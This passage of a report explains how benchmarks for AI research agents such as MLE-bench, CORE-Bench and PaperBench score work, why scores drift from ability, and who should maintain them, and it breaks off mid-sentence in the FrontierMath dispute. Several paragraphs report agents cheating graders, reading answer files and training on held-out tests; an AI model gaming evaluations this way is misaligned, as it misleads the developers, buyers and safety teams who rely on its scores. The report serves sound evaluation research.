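# Maintaining open benchmarks for AI research agents: who should run them, and how to check, version, retire and replace them

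## What these benchmarks measure and who uses the scores

A benchmark for AI research agents is a fixed set of research tasks with a rule for scoring each result. An AI research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research over many steps, using tools to write code, train models and run experiments, and acting on the results. The tasks range from predicting taxi fares to reproducing a paper's experiments from its text alone. A benchmark is open if outsiders can inspect its tasks, grading code and rules and run it themselves, even if some test data stay private. It also needs a maintainer, a person or organization that looks after it once it is released. The maintainer can change the tasks, grader, rules and leaderboard, and so can change which agent ranks first.

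Most of these benchmarks are recent. Two of the best known, MLE-bench and CORE-Bench, appeared in the autumn of 2024, and several generations of models have been tested on them since. To judge whether such a benchmark is working properly, you need to know its parts, and a single task shows nearly all of them.

### One task from start to score

OpenAI's MLE-bench turns old Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) screened 586 finished competitions by hand and kept 75. One task is to predict the fare of a taxi ride in New York City.

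The training data for that competition contain 55.4 million rides. Kaggle often keeps its test data private even after a competition has closed, so the OpenAI team made a new test set from the training data. The team normally set aside a tenth of the training data, but here that would have been more than five million rides, so it kept to the original test set's size of 9,914. Those rides form the held-out test set, which is used only for the final score and which neither the agent nor its developers should learn from.

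The agent starts with general instructions, which are the same for all 75 tasks, and the competition's description, which the team copied from Kaggle. It must train a model, run it on the test rides and save the predictions as a table at a fixed location. It may not fill in predictions from its own knowledge or look at other people's solutions, many of which are on public web pages. It has 24 hours and works in a container (a sealed-off software environment) with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU) and 440 GB of main memory. The agent can use a tool to check its file's format as often as it likes, but the tool never returns a score, so the agent cannot use it to tune its model against the test rides.

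A language model by itself only produces text. The software that supplies it with prompts, tools and memory is called a scaffold, or in some sources a harness. Chan and colleagues tested one model, GPT-4o, in three scaffolds. It won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle problems and repeatedly prompts the model to improve its solution until time runs out. It won medals in 4.4% with OpenHands and 0.8% with MLAB, two general-purpose scaffolds that tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes. A score on such a benchmark therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a table that lists only models is incomplete.

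The grader turns the agent's output into a score. On some benchmarks it is a person or another language model, but for taxi fares, a short program that compares predictions with true fares is enough. The resulting error means little by itself, so MLE-bench ranks it against a saved copy of the competition's final human leaderboard. It awards medals using Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on the number of teams. With a thousand teams or more, the top 10% earn at least bronze, the top 5% earn at least silver, and gold goes to the top ten places plus one for every 500 additional teams. With fewer than a hundred teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze. The headline score is the share of attempts that earn any medal.

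This gives MLE-bench a human baseline without the expense of hiring anyone. The baseline is rough because the test data often differ from those the human teams faced, the OpenAI team rewrote the grading code, and agents today can use methods that weren't available to teams in old competitions.

The best system in the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1% of them. GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours instead of 24. A second GPU made no clear difference, and in the logs that Chan and colleagues read, the agent never tried to use it. Anyone who compares two results needs to know how many attempts, how much time and what hardware each system had.

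Developers can submit results to a public leaderboard, where the leading entries had passed 60% by early 2026. Checking an entry takes a lot of compute. One pass through all 75 competitions at 24 hours each takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and the paper's default of three passes takes 5,400.

### The main families

Kaggle competitions have a clear question, clean data and a fixed measure of success. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real AI research often lacks all of these, and other groups have built benchmarks that test other parts of AI research.

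RE-Bench comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It consists of seven research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted under time limits. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) reports 71 of these human attempts. RE-Bench needs 640 GB of GPU memory for 8 to 32 hours, according to *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), and few university groups can spare that much.

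CORE-Bench and PaperBench both test whether an agent can reproduce published work, but CORE-Bench gives the agent the paper's code and data. The agent runs the code and answers questions about the output, and it passes a task only if every answer is right (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *CORE-Bench*). At the hardest level, the agent has to install all the software itself, with only a README file to guide it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) revised that level into version 1.1, which has 39 tasks.

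*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to rebuild 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without using the original code. Each paper has a marking scheme written with one of its authors. The schemes contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total, arranged as trees in which each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. A language model does the marking. The best one tested reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.83 against human experts' marks, so the grader adds some error to every result. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, taking the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1.

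In a newer group of benchmarks, the agent must improve on something that already exists. AIRS-Bench provides a problem, a dataset and a metric, but no starting code. ResearchGym provides a paper's code with the paper's own method removed. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) starts from a working baseline and withholds the test set until the agent's search is over. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gives the agent a raw language model and ten hours on one H100 GPU to train it for a particular test. The versions trained by the models' makers serve as the human reference.

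| Family | Benchmark | Owner | Tasks | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | MLE-bench | OpenAI | 75 | Share of attempts that earn a medal |
| Research engineering against experts | RE-Bench | METR | 7 | Automatic score, set beside human experts' scores |
| Reproduction of papers | CORE-Bench | Princeton University | 270 from 90 papers; 39 in version 1.1 | Share of tasks with every answer right |
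| Reproduction of papers | PaperBench | OpenAI | 20 | Weighted share of marking items passed |
| Improvement on existing work | AIRS-Bench | Meta, with Oxford and University College London | 20 | Position between the worst run (0) and the best published result (1) |
| Improvement on existing work | ResearchGym | TCS Research and Yale | 5, with 39 sub-tasks | Agent's result divided by the paper's |
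| Improvement on existing work | FML-bench | National University of Singapore and others | 18 | Gain over the baseline, as a share of the metric's range |
| Improvement on existing work | PostTrainBench | Tübingen institutes and Thoughtful Lab | 28 (4 models, 7 tests) | Weighted average of the trained models' test results |

Scores from different rows do not compare, even where they look alike. Suppose an agent reaches 90% accuracy on a task where the best published result is 94.2%, the starting baseline is 88% and the worst run by any agent got 50%. Under ResearchGym's rule it scores 0.90/0.942, or 0.96. Under FML-bench's rule it scores 0.02, because it gained two points out of a possible range of a hundred. AIRS-Bench uses

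$$\text{score} = \frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\text{best}})-\phi(s_{\min})}, \qquad \phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s-s_{\text{opt}}|,$$

where $s$ is the agent's result, $s_{\min}$ the worst run, $s_{\text{best}}$ the best published result and $s_{\text{opt}}$ a perfect one. The logarithm makes a step from 90% to 99% count as much as a step from 99% to 99.9%. Here the agent gets 0.75. There is a catch for the maintainer in $s_{\min}$: a new and weaker agent can lower it, and that lifts the scores of agents below the published best although none of them has changed.

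All eight benchmarks score tasks against criteria written beforehand, but much research consists of choosing the question and deciding what would settle it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to get past this limit in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, then asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. Still, the result is consistent with the benchmarks' design, and a high score on most of them is better evidence of research engineering than of research judgement.

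### Who relies on the scores

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between agents. Nadgir and colleagues call benchmarks the standard tool for comparing vendors. Buyers need to compare price as well as accuracy, so a good leaderboard lists both. For example, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved 24.4% of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks for about $120, and GPT-5 solved 26.7% for about $32. Newer models have long since overtaken both.

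AI companies could also use the scores in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that name dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each one calls for. Automated AI research is one such capability, because it could speed up the development of other capabilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that MLE-bench could contribute to three frameworks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Starace and colleagues name the same three for PaperBench. Both papers propose this as a possible use, which is not evidence that a company has based a decision on a score.

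Forecasters use the scores to track progress over time. Kirgis and colleagues point out that many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, and benchmarks provide some of the few numbers on that. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 9.9%, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 17.1% and Opus 4.6 23.2%, while the versions made by the base models' own developers scored 51.1%. For just one of the base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the developer's version.

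Forecasters also rely on METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself runs.

The evidence on governments mostly shows that they are involved with benchmarks. Kirgis and colleagues include six people who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Garikaparthi and colleagues built the agent that audits ResearchGym's logs on Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. Neither fact shows that a government has based a rule or decision on a benchmark score.

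If a benchmark score is too high, a laboratory pays for an agent that cannot do the work, a company holds back a release unnecessarily, and forecasters move their predicted dates earlier without good reason. If the score is too low, a company may unknowingly pass its own safety threshold and release the system without the safeguards that threshold requires. Buyers and safety teams use the same leaderboard, but scores that are too high are the greater risk for buyers, while scores that are too low are the greater risk for safety teams.

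CORE-Bench has shown both errors. Among the 45 tasks at its hardest level, Nadgir and colleagues found 15 with mistakes, such as a wrong answer key or a problem nobody could solve, and 20 in which an agent could reach the answer by a shortcut. The choice of scaffold can make scores just as misleading. On the corrected version, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in the benchmark's own scaffold and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex, at the same reasoning setting. A safety team that used only the benchmark's scaffold would have badly underrated GPT-5.4 and would have had little reason to suspect the scaffold, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in it.

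Benchmark maintainers have to catch four faults: errors, leaks, optimisation for the score, and saturation. Errors include wrong answers, broken data and faulty grading code, and MLE-bench's maintainers keep a public list of the ones in their benchmark. Leaks put tasks or solutions into a model's training data or within reach of its web search. In early tests for MLE-bench, GPT-4's base model was shown the first few rows of a well-known Kaggle dataset and could reproduce the next several. Optimisation for the score, the subject of Goodhart's law, includes both developers tuning a system to one benchmark and agents cheating the grader. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test they were supposed to prepare for. Saturation occurs when the top systems score too close to the ceiling for the benchmark to distinguish them, as has happened on CORE-Bench.

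## Why a score stops tracking research ability

Wrong answers and leaked solutions can spoil a benchmark even if nobody is trying to win it, but optimisation does more damage the more people care about the score. The economist Charles Goodhart described this pattern in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that any observed statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

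Neither version explains how the collapse happens. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant tried to explain it in 2018 by dividing Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In each mechanism, a proxy (here, the benchmark score) stands in for a goal (research ability).

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Regressional Goodhart needs no cheating and no tuning, only noise. A score is partly ability and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck. Suppose 20 agents are equally able and each score has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the leader will stand about 3.7 points above its true level. The figure comes from the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution,

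$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. For 20 agents it equals 1.87 standard errors. With 5 agents the leader's excess would be 2.3 points, and with 100 it would be 5.0, so the excess grows with the leaderboard even if no agent improves.

A standard error of 2 points is optimistic for this field. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each pass-or-fail task would need 625 tasks to get a standard error that small. On 39 tasks, the size of CORE-Bench's version 1.1, its standard error would be 8 points, and the highest score among 20 such agents would be about 15 points above their true pass rate. The standard error is usually smaller in practice, because most agents are nearly certain to pass some tasks and nearly certain to fail others.

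*Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. If true abilities have a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors in scores have a standard deviation of 2, the correction keeps 16/(16 + 4), or 80%, of an agent's lead over the average. An agent that scores 10 points above average therefore probably has a true ability about 8 points above average.

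That correction depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. With normally distributed discrepancies, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough, as in a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower ability.

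The AIRS-Bench formula could produce discrepancies that large because its logarithm has no upper limit. In the earlier example, the best published result was 94.2% and the worst run was 50%. Unless the maintainer capped the score, an agent that reached 99.99%, perhaps because the answers had leaked, would score about 4, compared with 1 for the best published result. One leaked task could then outweigh several tasks whose answers had not leaked.

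Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which score and ability used to rise together. On a Kaggle task where most entries are mediocre, a better score usually means that someone looked at the data and chose a sensible model. An agent with a lot of computing power can gain a last fraction of a point by averaging hundreds of models, but that gain is poor evidence of research ability. Maintainers will find this problem harder to foresee than noise, because ordinary entries show no sign of it.

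Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates with a goal, but intervening to raise the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, human data scientists who know many winning competition solutions tend to be more skilled, because experience brings both. But giving a research agent a tool that retrieves those solutions raises its medal rate without improving its ability to do research on a new problem.

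In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy on purpose. A developer might run an agent thirty times and submit the luckiest run, or an agent might read the answer file. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside the second possibility because the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but it warned that later models might not be. Models are now strong enough to use such strategies. According to *The Automated Understudy*, a commentary on Notes from the Circus, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026 at about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

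Repeating every run several times reduces the regressional error, but not the gains from a library of solutions or an exposed answer file, which recur in every run.

### How a test set leaks through its scores

Developers usually look at a system's test score, change something and test again. This reuse can cause adaptive overfitting, in which the system comes to fit the particular examples in the test set. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that the test set should ideally be kept in a vault and brought out only at the end of the analysis. If developers instead test repeatedly and keep the model with the lowest error, that error will understate the true error, sometimes substantially.

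When a model is built without any contact with a test set of $N$ examples, its measured error typically differs from its true error by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains. Developers can also test many models at once without much harm if they design them all in advance, because the largest gap between measured and true error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. This protection is lost when one model's score influences the design of the next.

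A score can stop tracking ability even if nobody sees the answers. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, submits 100 sets of random answers, and learns only the total score of each set. By luck, the totals scatter a point or two around 50%. The contestant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that all 100 sets score at least 50%, and then answers each question by a majority vote of the sets. The result gets about 60% of the test right, though it would still get only about 50% on new questions.

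With $k$ random submissions and $N$ questions, the expected score is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi N}}\right).$$

The same 100 submissions would reach about 79% on a test of 100 questions but only 53% on a test of 10,000.

For this reason another textbook, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), recommends keeping several test sets when running a series of challenges. After each round, the old test set becomes a validation set, which developers may use freely for tuning.

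### What researchers found on ImageNet and Kaggle

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning models on the same few image test sets for almost a decade, and theory gave them good reason to distrust the results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of the most popular benchmarks by building a second version of each test set. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in many more.

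The team copied the original procedures as closely as it could. The 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images came from the same parent collection as the old ones. The 10,000 new ImageNet images came from Flickr, with upload dates from a similar period to the originals. Two graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 images and crowd workers screened the ImageNet ones, with both groups following the original instructions. The team then tested a decade of published models on the new sets.

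Every model's accuracy fell, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the top model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed. In the paper's selection of 15 models, none moved more than three places.

To explain the drop, Recht and colleagues split it into three parts:

$$e(T_2) - e(T_1) = \underbrace{e(P_1) - e(T_1)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{e(P_2) - e(P_1)}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{e(T_2) - e(P_2)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

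Here $e$ is a model's error rate, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the old and new test sets, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the populations of images they were drawn from. Sampling error could account for only about one point of the drop on the new ImageNet set. Separating the other two gaps requires results from a series of models rather than just one. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost the most accuracy if adaptation had caused the drop.

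The models that scored highest on the old tests lost the least accuracy on the new ones. On ImageNet, new accuracy was close to 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a ten-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop occurred because their new images were slightly harder.

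A further experiment made the explanation more plausible. Crowd workers had to pick the images that showed a given object, and they picked some images more often than others. The team built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often workers had picked the images. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with the least-picked images and 2.1 points higher on the set with the most-picked. A maintainer who tries to rebuild a test in the same way can therefore shift scores by more than ten points without noticing.

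The experiment could not rule out adaptive overfitting in which reuse of the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the models' order and the slope would have been the same. Detecting this kind of overfitting requires a second test set from exactly the same source as the first, and Kaggle has been producing such pairs for years.

In each competition, Kaggle splits the test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout and can adapt to them, but Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end. Because both parts contain the same kind of data, the difference between the two scores estimates the adaptivity gap. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

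Thirty-four of these competitions used plain accuracy. In all but five, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within about two points, and public accuracy was higher about as often as private accuracy. One of the five had a flawed split. The other four had very small test sets, including one with 90 public examples and one with recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10% of entries, which should have adapted the most. In the four largest competitions, the gap for these entries was at most about one point.

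A stricter statistical test did show traces of overfitting, with more small gaps than chance should produce, especially among the top entries. But the test assumed that entries were independent, and many contestants probably used the same software libraries.

In practice, overfitting was much milder than theory allowed. The most popular competition drew 35,247 submissions, scored on 249,344 public examples. A single contestant who submitted that many sets of random guesses at yes-or-no questions could have reached 62% with the voting trick, yet the real contestants' public and private scores were almost the same. Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of overfitting in their own study, with little evidence for either. Researchers may respond only to clear improvements, which is the idea behind the Ladder, an algorithm for protecting leaderboards. Or the models they try may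 be too similar to exploit the quirks of one test set.

Maintainers can apply the Kaggle results only within limits. Roelofs and colleagues studied no regression tasks, in which the answer is a number, and they suggest a minimum of about 10,000 test examples. The taxi-fare task in MLE-bench is a regression task with 9,914 test rides. The study also compared scores and deliberately left out rank changes, because contestants with nearly equal scores can trade many places by chance. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) nonetheless cites the study as evidence that public ranks predict private ranks remarkably well.

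### Hardt's argument for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Kaggle study, makes a wider argument from results like these in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put their test sets on the internet, although statisticians had told them to lock the sets away. In theory, benchmarks should have failed, but they supported a decade of real progress in image recognition.

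Hardt argues that benchmarks worked because model rankings replicate across datasets, even though scores do not. Models that do better on CIFAR-10 mostly do better on ImageNet, and those that do better on ImageNet also do better on many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but consists of noisy images from the web. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of models, and that the accuracy figures mean little outside the dataset they came from.

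He doesn't offer the same reassurance about language models. Quanta Magazine's October 2026 interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, introduces him as someone who thinks AI benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable. The essay gives his reasons, which also apply to research agents.

One reason is that language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed text, so a weaker model can score higher because it was trained on more material that resembles the test. ImageNet-era models all learned from the same training set, so a better score pointed to a better design. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt develop this approach in the conference paper *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, in response to benchmarks that rank the same models differently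 even when they are meant to test similar skills. It would be hard to apply to research agents, because outsiders usually cannot retrain a commercial model freely and a benchmark with 20 or 75 tasks has little material to spare for training.

Another problem arises when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking. Hardt compares such benchmarks to elections, where every method of combining votes has defects. The more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. For example, adding a weak model can change the order at the top.

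For example, the worst run on each AIRS-Bench task sets the zero point for scores on that task. On a leaderboard that averages such scores over two tasks, a new agent could do so badly on task 1 that the distance between the worst run and the best published result doubles.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, before | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Agent B, before | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
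| Agent A, after | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Agent B, after | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

B now leads, even though neither agent has run again. Adding the newcomer brought A's and B's scores on task 1 closer together, so A's advantage there counts for less. A maintainer can prevent this by keeping the zero point fixed from the benchmark's release.

Hardt also doubts that language models can replace human graders when evaluating frontier models. Model judges favour their own output, and statisticians can correct for this bias with a few human grades. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human grades would.

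How useful a stable ranking is depends on who uses it. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A research team checking whether its new agent beats its old one needs only the direction of the difference, so a rough scale will do. A regulator or safety team deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold needs an accurate score. Koyejo regards the ImageNet result as proof that rankings can stay stable, but warns that reward hacking, saturation and training aimed at the benchmark can still overturn them. Even a perfect ranking would not be enough for the company safety frameworks that Chan and colleagues had in mind, because an eleven-point error in every score would leave the order intact but could put a system on the wrong side of the threshold.

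### Why research agents may be different

People tuned ImageNet models between tests, whereas a research agent can try hundreds of candidate solutions during a single 24-hour test. Whether this inflates its final score depends on the data it uses to compare them. If the agent validates candidates on part of its own training data, the search doesn't touch the held-out test set, and at worst the agent submits a candidate that isn't its best.

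A similar problem occurs in automated hyperparameter search, in which a program tries many settings for a learning algorithm. The search can settle on a setting that looks better in validation but does worse on fresh data than one it had already tried, which is called overtuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least slight overtuning in about 40% of runs. These programs only adjust settings, while an agent can rewrite the whole method, which gives it many more ways to fit noise. The size of that effect can't be estimated from the hyperparameter results.

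The danger is greater when the search uses held-out scores, a practice known as test-set feedback. MLE-bench's own checking tool returns no score, so a developer has to add such feedback deliberately. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate roughly doubled when a medal in any of eight attempts counted. An agent that could see its held-out scores and submit the best of eight attempts would get the same increase with no gain in ability.

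Research agents also run their own programs inside the test environment, where they may find answers, grading code or an open internet connection. Kaggle contestants only upload predictions to a server and have no access to the machine that holds the answers. This difference has the strongest evidence. According to Notes from the Circus, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The Kaggle study gives no reassurance here, because it measured what people do when they can see only their scores.

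Finally, these benchmarks have few tasks, which makes their scores noisy. With pass-or-fail scoring, the standard error at 50% accuracy is half a point on 10,000 images, 11 points on PaperBench's 20 papers and 19 points on RE-Bench's seven tasks. PaperBench and RE-Bench give partial credit, which reduces the noise, but their scores are still noisier than ImageNet's. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The range was so wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few to show where its limit lay.

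A single MLE-bench task can have thousands of test examples, and an agent that adapts to that task alone is in much the same position as a Kaggle contestant. But a developer who adjusts a scaffold after each full run is adapting to 75 medal results, a sample size closer to that of the tiny competitions that Roelofs and colleagues set aside as outliers.

Cost, however, may limit overfitting. Full runs of MLE-bench are so expensive that few developers can afford the thousands of full attempts that Kaggle contestants made between them. Many agents also run on the same few language models and may share their mistakes, which would make a benchmark harder to overfit, as Recht and colleagues suggested for image models. Both arguments are reasonable, but no measurements support either yet.

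The ImageNet and Kaggle studies included no research agents, so it is still unknown whether agents' rankings would hold on new tasks. A maintainer could test this by repeating the ImageNet design, which would mean collecting new competitions or papers from the same sources and years, applying the original screening rules, and rerunning the old agents. Running ten agents three times each on a new set as large as MLE-bench would take 54,000 GPU-hours. The maintainer would also need a second batch of tasks from after the models' training cutoff, because the training data may include solutions to older tasks. If the agents' ranking held on the first batch but not on the second, contamination would be a more likely cause than overfitting to the old tasks.

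## Choosing who maintains the benchmark

Testing whether agents' rankings hold on new tasks would require collecting the tasks, keeping the answers private, paying for 54,000 GPU-hours and publishing the result whatever it was. The companies that build the agents can afford this most easily, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the result. Choosing a maintainer mostly means deciding how much of the work to leave to these companies.

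### Roles and ties

Maintaining a benchmark involves six roles: paying for it, writing the tasks and grading code, holding the private answers, running the agents, judging disputes and publishing results. Different organizations can take on different roles. OpenAI wrote MLE-bench's tasks and controls its leaderboard, but entrants run their own agents and submit the results. Judging disputes gets less attention than the other roles, though it can change an agent's rank. A dispute might concern a wrong answer, suspected cheating or a run that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

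A maintainer is independent if it has no ties of money, ownership, access or competition to the groups it ranks. Five ties weaken independence:

- Funding: a ranked company pays for the benchmark, or for much of the maintainer's other work.
- Ownership: a ranked company owns the tasks, and can decide who else may see them, or it owns part of the maintainer.
- Early access to answers: a ranked company can see private answers before its competitors can, or when they never will.
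- Entering one's own agent: the maintainer ranks an agent that it built.
- Reliance on a developer for model access: the maintainer can test a model only if the developer allows it, and the developer can refuse next time.

A grant with no conditions gives the donor little control over the scores, although funding attracts the most suspicion. Early access to answers can raise a score unintentionally, because the answers can end up in a developer's training data without the developer noticing. Relying on a developer for access to a model matters most before the model's release, because afterwards anyone can pay to use it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as working in a "lopsided power dynamic" with the companies they assess.

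### What a competitor could do

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, has criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports her argument that this can bias the results. The results could be biased even if every number a company published were accurate.

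A developer that maintains a benchmark could bias it toward its own agent, starting with the choice of tasks. Suppose agents A and B each succeed on 45 of 75 tasks. Both succeed on 30, both fail on 15, and only one succeeds on each of the other 30. If the maintainer had drawn a different 75 tasks from a pool of several hundred, the gap between these equally able agents would typically have been about 7 percentage points in either direction. If A's developer drew up five reasonable-looking selections and kept the one most favorable to A, A would lead by about 8 points.

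Corrections give a company another opportunity to favor its own agent. Suppose A's developer searches for errors only among the 30 tasks that A failed, finds six flawed ones and withdraws them. B had passed half of the tasks that A failed, so it probably loses three passes. A now has 45 out of 69, or 65%, and B has 42 out of 69, or 61%. All six errors may be real, but the selective search has given A a four-point lead. Nadgir and colleagues found mistakes in a third of CORE-Bench's hardest tasks, so such a search could find many errors. A company could also delay fixing a fault that helps its agent until after a product launch.

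A company with the private answers can benefit without training on them, by scoring dozens of experimental models and keeping the design choices that raise the score. A competitor that gets one official score per release can't do this.

Finally, a company can withhold poor results. If two equally good agents run on eight benchmarks, each will lead on about four by luck. A company that publishes only the four where its agent leads appears to have won every time. Private testing before a leaderboard entry goes public has a similar effect.

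An independent maintainer could do all of this too, but would have less reason to. The argument for independence rests on companies' motive and opportunity to tilt a benchmark in their favor. There is little direct evidence of how often they have done so with benchmarks for research agents.

FML-bench shows a milder conflict that can arise in ordinary research. Zou and colleagues ran six existing agents on its 18 tasks and noticed that greedy search, which keeps any change that improves the result, did well where small code changes often helped, while agents that explored several approaches did better where few changes helped. The team then built its own agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts greedily, branches out when progress stalls, and outperformed all six. Zou and colleagues had studied how the six agents behaved on the benchmark before designing their own, an advantage the other agents'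 developers didn't have. Building the agent was still a sensible way to test the idea, and they call the support preliminary.

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared an agent from their company, Weco AI, with others on FML-bench. They left out AdaptiveSearch because they wanted only competitors whose developers had worked independently of the benchmark. Weco's agent came first, with an average improvement of 19.6%, against 19.3% for the best of the original six. The standard error was about one point, and Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that the leading agents are close together relative to the noise.

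Leaving out AdaptiveSearch did not remove every connection between FML-bench and the companies whose agents it tested. Zhengyao Jiang of Weco is an author of both papers, and an earlier Weco agent, AIDE, was among the original six. Another author of FML-bench works at Meta, where researchers built AIRA, also one of the six. AIDE finished in the middle and AIRA last, so neither company seems to have gained from its connection. Both papers list their authors' employers, but readers have to compare the lists to find the overlap.

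### The dispute over FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over ownership concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress, announced it in November 2024. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%.

That day, the fifth version of Epoch's paper on FrontierMath thanked OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's support. To prevent leaks, Epoch had made them sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email or put them in online editors. Many had assumed that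 no AI company would see the answers.

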